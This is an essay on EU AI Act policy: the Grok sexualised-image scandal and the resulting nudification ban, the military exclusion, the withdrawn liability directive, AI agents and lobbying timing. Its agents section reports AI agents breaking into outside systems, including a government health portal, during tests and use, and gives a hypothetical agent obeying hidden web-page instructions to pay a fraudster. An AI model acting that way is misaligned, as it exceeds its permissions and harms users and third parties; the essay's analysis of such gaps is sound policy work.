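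A lawmaker in 2023 could therefore believe that somebody else was dealing with the problem. But the directive on violence against women punishes the person who spreads a picture, and a company that sells an undressing service usually doesn't spread the pictures itself.

### Grok and the reopened Act

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission reopened the AI Act with its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the Act and postpone its high-risk rules. In EU usage, an "omnibus" is a bill that amends existing law in many places at once. This one contained no new bans.

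Forty days later, on 29 December, the social media platform X gave its users a tool for altering photos of real people with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, users could have it undress people or put them in bikinis or sexual positions. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

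Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced became well known. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images of men, women and children in the eleven days to 8 January. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that 23,000 of these showed children.

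The second estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* counts 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. With a sample that large, chance could move the estimated total by only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is much less precise because it rests on roughly 100 images. Software helped sort the images, so its mistakes also affect the totals. The larger uncertainty is what "sexualised" means, since a picture of a woman in a bikini can count. That question became important when lawmakers had to define what they were banning.

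Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. The Commission began its own in January under the Digital Services Act, as Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) notes. The Omnibus was under consideration, and neither Parliament nor the Council had yet committed to a position on it.

### From amendment to law

The Council and the European Parliament both included a ban in their positions within thirteen weeks of the launch of Grok's feature. Ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 13 March 2026. Two parliamentary committees backed Parliament's position by 101 votes to 9 on 18 March, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament adopted it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and negotiators held their first trilogue the same day.

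Press accounts mostly credit Parliament for the ban. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member who was one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the file, with leading the push for it. He fits Kingdon's idea of a policy entrepreneur, but the governments finished their text first, and it was more detailed than Parliament's, though the dates alone don't show who had the idea.

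The talks then failed on 28 April. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises reporting that they broke down over machinery and medical devices, which the centre-right in Parliament wanted to leave to the laws for those products. This dispute did not concern the ban, but the ban was in the same bill, so it was delayed until negotiators reached a deal nine days later, on 7 May.

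European Parliament Research gives the final vote in June as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Members were voting on the whole Omnibus, so the drop in support since March is little evidence of how they viewed the ban. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, so companies had about four months to add safeguards.

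### How the text narrowed

The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note of 17 April, sets the two institutions' positions side by side and adds a compromise. The final wording is in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | Parliament, March 2026 | Council, March 2026 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Realistic images and videos | Also audio and similar material | Also audio and similar material |
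| Consent that makes it lawful | Consent | Explicit, informed and specific consent | Explicit, informed and specific consent |
| Safeguards that excuse a provider | "Effective" measures | "Effective" measures | "Reasonable and adequate" measures |
| Whose use is banned | Any deployer's, unless effective measures are in place | Any deployer's, if the system lacks effective safeguards | Deployers who use the system for this purpose |
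| Child sexual abuse material | Not mentioned | Banned | Banned |

The adopted rule bars providers from selling two kinds of system. The first is a system intended to make the forbidden material, such as a typical nudification app. The second is a general tool, such as an image editor, that lacks the required safeguards and for which undressing people is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Without the second category, the ban would have missed Grok, which xAI could describe as a general chatbot.

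The word "reproducible" excludes one-off results. The result must also be possible without significant technical modification, so a provider isn't liable if somebody rebuilds its model to remove the protections. A sentence in the April document said that a provider would not be excused because the result took special prompts or several attempts. The final recitals omit that sentence, although they call for providers to prepare for foreseeable ways around their safeguards.

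The change from "effective" to "reasonable and adequate" is the concession that matters most to companies. The recitals list examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If users of an editor make a million undressing requests and its filters stop 99.9% of them, a thousand pictures still get through. The law sets no figure for judging whether that is good enough.

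Negotiators also fixed a fault in the rule on users. The Council's March text banned the use of any system that lacked the safeguards, whatever the user did with it. Taken literally, that text meant an advertising agency would have broken the law by drawing cars with a badly protected image generator. Under the adopted text, only the generator's provider would be breaking the law in that case.

A passage in square brackets in the April compromise would have excluded conduct from the ban on use if the directives on child abuse or on violence against women already covered it. That would have removed much of the worst behaviour from the AI Act. The adopted law drops the passage and lets both sets of rules apply, provided that nobody is punished twice for the same act.

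The rule got wider in a few places. The April definition of intimate parts included "fully exposed" buttocks and the female nipple, while the final recital covers exposed buttocks and breasts. The recital also counts a realistic voice.

But the recitals exempt realistic pictures of partly nude people, for example in bikinis, if they show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. An unknown and possibly large share of the Grok pictures that caused the outrage would therefore be lawful under the ban they led to, so the three million figure is a poor measure of what the ban prevents. Lawmakers had an argument for the exemption, since a clothing shop's virtual fitting room also shows people in swimwear, and the recitals explicitly mention such tools.

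The ban on child sexual abuse material came from the Council's text. By 17 April both sides had agreed to cover the material and defined it by reference to the 2011 directive, so there was little left to draft. The ban applies regardless of consent and even if the child shown is not a real, identifiable one. It exempts people allowed to handle such material under national law, such as police investigators. The recitals also protect testers who try to make a system produce it to check its safeguards.

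### Why it took months

Unlike ChatGPT's release, the Grok affair was a focusing event by Birkland's definition. It was sudden, it harmed an identifiable group, and politicians and the public learned of it at the same time. It also involved a large, famous company, whereas earlier cases had involved obscure apps.

The Almendralejo case had several of these features but did not change the AI Act, and its timing was different. By September 2023, Parliament and the Council had both settled their positions, neither of which mentioned nudification, and adding a ban would have required a new mandate in negotiations that were already overloaded. Grok's feature happened to appear after the Commission had reopened the Act and about ten weeks before either institution finalised its position, whereas ChatGPT had appeared just too late to influence the Council's 2022 text.

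The Omnibus also had to pass before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start, so anything attached to it had the same deadline. A separate bill on nudification would first have needed a Commission proposal.

Once the bill was open, its drafters needed little new material. Article 5 of the Act already had eight bans, with fines attached, and the Act requires the Commission to review that list every year. Adding two more bans left the rest of the law unchanged. The phrases about intimate parts and sexually explicit activities closely follow the 2024 directive on violence against women. In Kingdon's framework, a proposal needs ready wording like this. Criminal lawyers had also done the "softening up" (getting people used to the idea) without thinking about the AI Act.

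Opposition was weak. It is hard to lobby publicly for apps that make fake nude images of strangers, and the word "reasonable" could give companies selling general image tools most of what they needed. The Council's April note records that both institutions wanted to cover both kinds of material and to draw the bans narrowly. The remaining arguments were about scope and safeguards.

The ban may also have made the rest of the Omnibus easier to vote for. Fudan University sees the outcome as a trade in which industry-minded groups got delays, groups concerned with rights kept certain safeguards, and the ban addressed a concern shared across parties. Parliament's headline announcing its March vote mentioned both the delay and the ban. Members who disliked postponing the high-risk rules could point to the ban as something the bill added. Nobody has shown that this changed votes, and it can't have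 decided the March vote, which had 569 in favour.

Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, is less pleased with the speed. She compares the ban with the addition of general-purpose AI to the Act after ChatGPT, and sees both as hurried expansions of the law in response to events. Events did prompt both, but the ban's drafting was less rushed. Lawyers worked on its text for eight weeks between the Council's first version and the deal, while the compute threshold for systemic risk in general-purpose AI changed tenfold in eight days.

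The case also raises the old question of what counts as a change of policy image. The 2024 Act treated a sexual deepfake as a misleading picture, for which a label is a sensible remedy. The 2026 recitals call the same picture "sexual violence and abuse", which a label does not remedy.

### Does the ban add anything?

A sceptic could argue that nearly everything in the Grok affair was already illegal somewhere. The Commission was able to open its case against X in January without a nudification ban. Privacy law restricts what companies may do with photos of identifiable people, child abuse images were a crime in every member state, and the directive on violence against women will make publishing fake sexual images a crime across the EU. On this view, lawmakers chose a ban because it was the easiest way to be seen to act.

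The objection is right about the pictures but mostly wrong about the software. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography: four men and 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The 50 include members with only weak traces, such as old search results for pages that may never have held a picture. The search found manipulated images of eight members, all women. It also found the names of 22 members on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification app beside a politician's biography or portrait.

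Those gateway sites show what the older rules miss. Shultz and colleagues write that EU law acts only after the harm is done, relies on victims to find and report the images, and puts its strictest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the material sits on small sites, often abroad. The new ban applies to the seller before any picture exists, which no earlier EU rule clearly did, but it does not help anyone get a picture taken down. For that reason, Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, reads it alongside the reporting procedures in the Digital Services Act. Shultz and colleagues add that EU law still has no fixed deadline for removal, while the United States and Britain now require it within 48 hours.

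The criticism that the ban is symbolic is stronger when applied to the people who make the pictures. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. A schoolboy who uses an app at home to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude therefore does not break the AI Act, even if the app is illegal to sell. Criminal law may apply if he shares the picture. If he only keeps it, whether criminal law applies depends on his country and the girl's age.

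Enforcement is likely to be strongest against large platforms, which need it least. The Omnibus gives the Commission supervisory powers over AI systems built into very large platforms, so it can deal with Grok on X directly. Most nudification apps are small, and their owners are hard to find. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized companies face whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An app with sales of €2 million a year could be fined at most €140,000. Authorities can also order a banned system off the market, which would hurt such a business more, if they can reach it.

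Greens/EFA, a group in Parliament that supports the ban, is already calling for its enforcement on its campaign page *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Guidance on what counts as a reasonable safeguard is also unfinished. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines the day the ban took effect, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027.

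## Military use, civil liability and AI agents: left out for different reasons

No institution had a ban on nudification apps in its negotiating position in 2023, so earlier pressure might have got one into the original AI Act. Other gaps in the law have different causes. Lawmakers left out military AI on purpose, although EU bodies had discussed it for years. The Commission put compensation for victims into a separate proposal, which it later withdrew. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were barely on sale when negotiators finished the text.

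### Military use and national security

Autonomous weapons were among the first AI dangers that EU bodies discussed. Parliament called for an international ban in September 2018, and the Commission's expert group listed them among its critical concerns that December. But Article 2 of the Commission's 2021 proposal excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes".

The legal reason is that member states keep most powers over defence and security. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. *European Defence*, an analysis by the Swedish research institute SIEPS, names this article as the main reason governments still control key parts of the EU's defence cooperation. The treaty also rules out ordinary legislation in foreign and security policy, where governments usually decide unanimously. The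 AI Act is mainly a market law, which the Council can pass by majority. An article on autonomous weapons would therefore have allowed a majority of governments to set rules for every member state's army.

In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency widened the exclusion by adding "or national security" to the Commission's sentence, in the same draft that exempted general-purpose AI. The Council of the European Union justified the addition with Article 4(2), and argued in a recital that public international law was a better framework for AI used with lethal force. The Act would still apply if somebody used a military system for another purpose. Security ministries had been following the bill closely. According to a Council progress report, interior and justice ministers discussed it in July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed it, and officials held a special workshop on policing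 in September.

Opponents also reacted quickly. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (March 2022), endorsed by EDRi, Access Now and other groups, argued that the treaty did not require such a broad exclusion. In a 2020 case about communications data, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its aim is national security. ECNL also pointed out that intelligence services and the police can use the same software. Its example was Pegasus, spyware that its maker, NSO Group, presented as a security tool and that police forces allegedly abused in ordinary investigations.

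ECNL also supplied replacement wording that would have excluded only military and defence operations under the EU's foreign and security policy, with no general exclusion for national security. It did this nine months before governments adopted their position, early enough for the proposal to be considered.

SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the Council's position of December 2022 excluded military, defence and national security purposes. Parliament's own exclusion in 2023 did not cover national security, but the governments prevailed in the final talks. The adopted Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for any of the three purposes, whether a public body or a private company is involved. A firm that sells face-recognition software only to an intelligence service has no duties under the Act for that product, but it would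 have them if it sold the same software to the police.

The treaty explains only part of this outcome. In 2009 the EU used its market powers to pass directives on defence procurement and on moving military goods between member states, so it could probably have set some rules for selling military software. The court's ruling on national security also left room for duties on private suppliers. But the governments that wanted the exclusion had votes in the Council and a respectable legal argument, and raising the issue sooner would not have changed either.

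### Compensation for harm caused by AI

The AI Act lets people complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision, but it gives them no right to compensation. The Commission wanted to deal with compensation in another law. It had set up an expert group on liability in 2018, the same year as its group on AI ethics.

In October 2020, Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, which would have made them pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong. Most businesses that answered the European Commission's consultation considered this disproportionate. The Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as the AI Liability Directive, was much milder, leaving national rules on fault and damage as they were and changing only how a victim could prove a claim.

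Suppose a CV-ranking tool puts an applicant last, and she sues the company that made it. In a typical fault-based claim, she has to prove that

- the company was at fault, for example because it skipped the required bias checks,
- this fault affected her ranking, and
- the ranking cost her the job.

The company holds nearly all the evidence about its own conduct. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the company to disclose the relevant records once the applicant had shown that her claim was plausible. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care. Once fault was established, the court would also have presumed that the fault had affected the ranking. The company could have rebutted both presumptions, and the applicant would still have had to prove that the ranking cost her the job.

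These rules were weaker for AI outside the high-risk category. Courts could not have ordered disclosure, and would have presumed the causal link only if proving it was excessively difficult.

Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) also uses recruitment as its example, but the directive would have helped job applicants less than this suggests. EU equality law already makes an employer disprove discrimination once an applicant has shown facts that suggest it. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that a recital in the proposal excluded damage caused by a human decision if the AI had only given advice. Many companies would say that their recruiters make the decisions and the AI only advises them. The article's author, Cristina Frattone, thought courts could have avoided this result by following the Court of Justice's ruling on credit scores, which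 looked at how much the lender relied on the score. The directive would probably have helped more with harms other than discrimination, such as a credit score based on faulty data.

### When the Commission withdrew the directive

Published accounts of the withdrawal give different dates, because the Commission took several steps over eight months.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission adopts the proposal | 28 September 2022 |
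| Commission announces that it intends to withdraw it | 11 February 2025 |
| Commission approves the withdrawal | 16 July 2025 |
| Official Journal publishes the withdrawal | 6 October 2025 |

The February date comes from the European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), the annexes to its work programme. The July decision is in the Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), the notice in the Official Journal, and the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) confirms the three dates from 2025. Silicon Republic reported the directive as withdrawn two days after the announcement, when it was still formally pending. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, a news summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly dates the withdrawal to February 2026.

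Frattone thinks American pressure may have played a part in the withdrawal of the liability directive, but that the directive was already in trouble. US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the day the Commission announced the withdrawal. The Commission could not have prepared its list of 37 withdrawals in response to a speech that day, though American objections were already known. Parliament and the Council also had months to object before the Commission made its decision final.

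### Why the separate law failed

The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the proposed AI liability rules was "no foreseeable agreement". It had already written in 2022 that governments are reluctant to reform private law together because their legal traditions differ. *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a general lack of interest among governments.

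Parliament also suspended work on the directive until the AI Act was finished, because the directive used the Act's definitions and relied on records the Act would require. According to the European Parliament's web page *AI liability directive*, the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024, nearly two years after the original. Two months later, a study by Parliament's research service recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and eventually turning it into a regulation on all software. These ideas reopened the directive's basic design when the Commission wanted to cut the burden of regulation.

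In May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. Axel Voss, who was in charge of the file, wanted to continue and had planned a plenary vote for February 2026. Euronews reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the directive would have led member states to apply the rules in different ways. Her criticism is fair, because the text left fault to national law, but governments had wanted to keep their own law.

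The directive had little support from business. The Commission estimated that it would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market by reducing legal uncertainty. Frattone doubts that companies would have gained much, because they would still have needed advice on each country's liability law. The main beneficiaries would have been future victims, who rarely know in advance that they will need such a law.

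The EU did pass another liability law that covers AI. On the same day in September 2022, the Commission proposed a revision of the Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without victims having to prove fault. Parliament and the Council adopted the revision in October 2024. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and has its own rules on disclosing evidence. The original directive dates from the 1980s, so the revision updated a law that member states already shared, whereas the AI Liability Directive would have changed 27 national ones.

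The revised directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers only certain harms, mainly injury, damage to private property and loss of data. The rejected applicant could not use it to claim for lost wages alone.

The compensation proposal therefore had an early start, an expert report, a complete legal text and a sponsor in Parliament, so earlier warnings would have added little. Its supporters might have done better by refusing to wait for the AI Act, or by moving some of its rules on evidence into the Act while governments still wanted a deal. But governments might have objected to those rules in either law.

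### What the Act says about agents

An AI agent works through a task in several steps, deciding what to do next and using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. In 2023 most people who had heard of agents knew them from experiments like Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop and often got stuck. The AI Act was already in force when Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024 and OpenAI followed with an agent called Operator in January 2025.

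The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", a phrase that was already in the recitals of the 2021 proposal. Recital 110 also lists a model's autonomy and its access to tools among the factors in systemic risk, and mentions the danger that a model might use tools to control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure.

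According to the European Commission, Recital 111 lists autonomy, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for placing a model in the systemic-risk class. The Commission could therefore place a model that was unusually good at acting alone in this class, even if it fell below the compute threshold.

These provisions apply to the model, but an agent also has tools, instructions and permissions, which a different company may have added. For example, a travel company might build a booking assistant on another firm's model and give it access to customers' inboxes and payment cards. The assistant might then follow instructions hidden in a web page and send €2,000 to a fraudster. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, its developer must assess large-scale dangers, but probably not this one. Booking travel is not a high-risk use, so the travel company mainly has to tell customers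 that they are dealing with AI. Payment or contract law may help the customer, but the new product liability rules do not cover a purely financial loss.

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about how far the GPAI rules cover AI agents. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argued in its 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve* that the Act does cover agents, mainly through the duties on the systemic-risk models that many of them run on, and also through the high-risk rules if the agent's use is on the Act's high-risk list. On this reading, a developer that knows customers will build agents with its model has to test how the model behaves with tools.

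On a narrower reading, the duties cover only the model itself. Once another company has connected it to a bank account, the risk depends on choices that the model's developer did not make and may not know about. The travel company does not take over the developer's duties either. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and connecting tools uses no training compute.

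In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes dividing duties according to who controls the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can prevent it. The article covers general-purpose AI as a whole, but applying its principles to the booking assistant shows why duties are hard to divide for agents. Each party could have prevented the loss, since the developer controls how readily the model obeys hidden instructions, the travel company controls the assistant's access to money, and the customer decides what to ask for.

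The broad reading is more convincing for dangers on the scale of systemic risk, because the recitals explicitly mention autonomy and tools, but much less convincing for ordinary losses like the €2,000. The gap is smaller if one company makes both the model and the agent, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, because that company then has both sets of duties and the AI Office can supervise the agent as well as the model.

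### Incidents that came after the deal

The Digital Omnibus, the law that banned nudification apps, was the first chance to add rules on agents. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, when agents had been on sale for about a year. DeepLearning.AI's summary of the deal reached on 7 May 2026 mentions no rules on agents.

The most striking evidence became public too late for that law. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. One agent got into an Australian government health data portal in June, and the government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

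In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It published the first disclosure on 30 July, three days after the Omnibus took effect.

The Grok scandal broke before the Council and Parliament fixed their positions on the Omnibus, but most of the agent incidents happened after the negotiators had finished, and the public learned of them even later. These incidents meet part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since they were sudden and pointed to greater harm. But the harm they did was mostly small, and the companies involved largely controlled when outsiders heard about it. Unlike a flood, a break-in by an agent may stay unknown to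 the public for months.

The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the Act's scope. Several happened during a company's own tests, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. This exclusion also goes back to the Slovenian draft of November 2021. In the adopted Act, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a simulation that accidentally reaches somebody else's computers counts as such testing. Providers of systemic-risk models also have to deal with risks that arise during development, which may close some of the gap for the largest companies.

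### Which omissions could earlier advocacy have changed?

One way to test whether a risk was left out because it was raised too late is to imagine the same advocates making the same proposal two years earlier, with everything else unchanged. If the same people would have refused it for the same reasons, timing was not the main obstacle. The answer depends on whether anyone could have put the problem into legal wording at that time, whether a suitable proposal reached lawmakers before their positions were fixed, and who had the power to refuse it. For the original AI Act, Parliament and the Council had both fixed their positions by 14 June 2023.

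| Omission | Could drafters describe it by then? | Was there a proposal in time? | Main obstacle | Would an earlier start have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Yes | Yes, for a ban on autonomous weapons by international agreement | Governments' powers over defence | Very unlikely |
| National security | Yes | Yes, in March 2022 | Governments' opposition | Unlikely |
| Compensation | Yes | Yes, as a separate directive in 2022 | Governments' reluctance and the wait for the AI Act | Only by changing the vehicle |
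| Agents | Only in general terms | None in any institution's position | Hardly any products to regulate | Probably only a little |
| Sexual deepfake apps | Yes, since 2019 | None in any institution's position | Nobody in charge had taken it up | Quite possibly |

The test requires judgement, especially about the last column. If nobody makes a proposal, lawmakers who would have rejected it never have to say so. Nudification apps are the clearest case for an earlier start partly because lawmakers accepted a ban within months once somebody proposed it.

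An earlier push for rules on agents could have made more difference to the Omnibus than to the original Act. In 2023, drafters would have had to guess what the products would look like to write a detailed rule, and could have managed little more than general wording on autonomy and tools. By the time the Council and Parliament settled their positions on the Omnibus in March 2026, agents were on sale and The Future Society had been writing about them for nine months. Even then, lawmakers would have had to act before the incidents that now make the case for a rule easiest to explain.

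## When to press for a rule on a new risk

The table compares AI agents with the other cases on the same seven facts. It starts with the concern that EU bodies raised first and ends with the newest.

| Concern | First official mention | First draft clause | Trigger | Ready wording | Vehicle | Final text | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 2016, Parliament | June 2023, one word | ChatGPT, pause letter | Not before 2023 | Bill under negotiation | A phrase in a recital; a named risk in the Code | August 2025 |
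| Compensation | 2017, Parliament | September 2022 | None | Yes | Separate directive | Withdrawn | Never |
| Military use | 2018, Parliament | April 2021, as an exclusion | None | Yes, for a narrower exclusion | Original bill | Exclusion, widened to national security | Never |
| Live police identification | 2018, expert group | April 2021 | None | Yes | Original bill | Ban with exceptions | February 2025 |
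| Discrimination in hiring and credit | 2019, expert group | April 2021 | None sudden | Yes | Original bill | Duties for listed uses | December 2027 |
| GPAI models | 2021, Council | November 2021, as an exemption | None at first, then ChatGPT | Yes, from May 2022 | Bill under negotiation | Duties for all providers | August 2025 |
| Sexual deepfake apps | 2022, Commission, in another bill | March 2026 | Grok | Yes | Omnibus | Ban | December 2026 |
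| Systemic risk | 2023, Council | November 2023 | ChatGPT, then the autumn summits | Partly, borrowed | Bill in its last talks | Extra duties for the top models | August 2025 |
| AI agents | 2023, in a recital | None | Incidents of 2026 | No | Omnibus, already agreed | Indirect, through the top models | August 2025 |

The three oldest concerns did worst. Raising a concern early helped only when it also suited the kind of law the Commission was writing, as the concerns about hiring software and live police identification did.

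Every concern that led to binding rules had a bill still open to changes, someone in the negotiations who wanted the rule, and wording that officials could adapt. The compute threshold for systemic risk is a partial exception, because negotiators seem to have settled the number in days. Compensation failed even though it had both wording and a sponsor.

A shock is neither necessary nor sufficient to get a rule into the Act. The police ban, the hiring rules and the first duties for general-purpose AI all entered the text without one. The Almendralejo case was clearly a shock, but it did not change the Act.

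A concern's age is also a poor guide to when its rules start. The hiring duties will start 79 months after their first draft clause, while the police ban took 45 months, the systemic-risk duties 20 and the deepfake ban less than nine. Much of this difference arises because an early clause can't take effect until the rest of the law is finished. But the two oldest sets of binding rules, the police ban and the hiring duties, were both in the original bill, and the ban started six months after the Act entered into force, while the hiring duties will start 40 months after.

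These patterns are weaker than they look in a table. Seven yes-or-no facts can combine in 128 ways, and nine cases cover at most nine of those combinations, so several quite different explanations will fit the evidence. The cases are also not independent, because negotiators traded some of these rules against each other in the same all-night session, under the same election deadline.

Hindsight is also a problem because knowing which concerns succeeded makes it tempting to call the wording behind a success "ready" and the wording behind a failure "vague". The evidence also leaves out concerns that nobody raised. Settling how much ChatGPT's arrival mattered would require rerunning 2023 with ChatGPT arriving a year later, which is impossible.

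### What studies of lobbying find

Political scientists have avoided some of these problems by studying EU lobbying across many laws. Their results suggest that different things work before and after a proposal.

Before the Commission proposes a law, visible public support seems to count for more than expertise. Stevens's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* describes a study of 56 EU policy issues that used 37 interviews with Commission officials, 148 with lobbyists and 818 media articles. Stevens measured influence by checking whether a group got what it wanted on the agenda and by asking groups how influential they thought they had been. Citizen groups shaped the agenda more than business groups did, but only when they attracted media attention. The groups' own ratings are weak evidence, because lobbyists have reasons to overstate their influence.

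Stevens (2024) followed one Commission proposal through both stages and argued that pressure works while the Commission is choosing its priorities, and that expert knowledge works better once officials are drafting. Reclaim Your Face and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) fit this rather well. Reclaim Your Face ran a public campaign before the AI Act was proposed and got a ban into the proposal. FLI sent draft articles to lawmakers who were already rewriting the text.

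For the stage after a proposal, the best numbers come from Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*. They took 70 proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010 and interviewed the officials responsible, 95 interviews in all. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 lobbying positions on them, and placed each position on a scale from 0 to 100. They also marked the outcome and the point where policy would have stayed without a new law. A group's success is

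success = |wanted position − no-law position| − |wanted position − outcome|

One of the issues was tyre noise. Manufacturers wanted no change, so their position was 0, the same as having no law. Environmental groups were at 100, and the outcome was 75. The environmental groups ended up 25 points from their goal, compared with 100 without a law, so they gained 75 points and the manufacturers lost 75.

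Across the whole sample, 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost, while 39% of business groups gained and 44% lost. Business groups did much better under procedures that give Parliament only a limited role, where their average score was about 24, than under the procedure that gives it equal power, where their average was −3. The AI Act went through the equal-power procedure.

A citizen group can score well on these figures without influencing anybody, because citizen groups usually want new rules, the Commission proposes new rules, and most proposals become law. Dür and colleagues make this point themselves, and note that the median outcome was still closer to what business wanted. Their data also start from the proposal, so they don't cover concerns that the Commission left out. The figures do support trying to get a subject into the proposal, since most of what is proposed becomes law.

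The evidence on the fallback, pressing for a rule after the Commission has made its proposal, is thinner. According to Rasmussen, lobbyists long turned to the European Parliament when the Commission had ignored them, but Rasmussen doubts Parliament's reputation as the defender of weakly organised interests. Trilogues don't normally offer a special opening either. In *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission’s success in legislative negotiations*, Laloux measured how many words Parliament and the Council changed in proposals adopted between 1999 and 2016. After separating out the 19% of laws on which the institutions had nothing to negotiate, Laloux concluded that trilogues had not reduced the Commission's ability to keep its text. If that is right, the AI Act's rules on systemic risk are an unusual case and a bad model to plan around.

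Only one of these studies tests early lobbying directly. *Is there a first mover advantage in lobbying?* (2023) surveyed interest groups in ten European democracies about Covid-19 policies and found that groups which lobbied earlier had more influence. The advantage was smaller for groups that the policy hardly affected, and it varied with the number of staff. Early lobbying may therefore help less for organisations that raise AI risks on the public's behalf, since they have few staff and no business at stake. The finding may also not apply to the AI Act because Covid rules went from idea to law in weeks, while the Act took three years.

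### Was it a mistake to add rules late?

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the 2021 proposal, thinks the late additions spoiled the law. In a September 2025 interview with the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he said ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". The Silicon Continent article adds that lawmakers attached a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished bill without a careful process and without adapting the risk categories. Mazzini would now stop the law or change it substantially, and would have preferred to close specific legal gaps one at a time.

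Silicon Continent is more critical of the Act than Mazzini is, but acknowledges that many of the Act's faults have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The rules for educational software and the layers of national authorities were in the draft before ChatGPT was released.

Andrea Renda made a milder version of the complaint in *EU policymakers* (2023), which the Brussels think tank CEPS published twelve days before the final trilogue. He said Parliament's additions were competently drafted and responded to real needs, but he objected to their timing. New provisions that appear in trilogues have no impact assessment, and outsiders can't take part in writing them. He also thought the EU had lost its lead because of the delay, since China and the United States had acted in the meantime.

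Renda offered three alternatives. The AI Office could have written guidance on how model developers and their customers should cooperate. Lawmakers could have reused the bill's voluntary codes of conduct for general-purpose AI, as he and Alex Engler had suggested more than a year earlier. Or they could have used "sunrise clauses" to warn companies that rules would follow if a named problem persisted, such as copyright infringement or a refusal to share information with customers.

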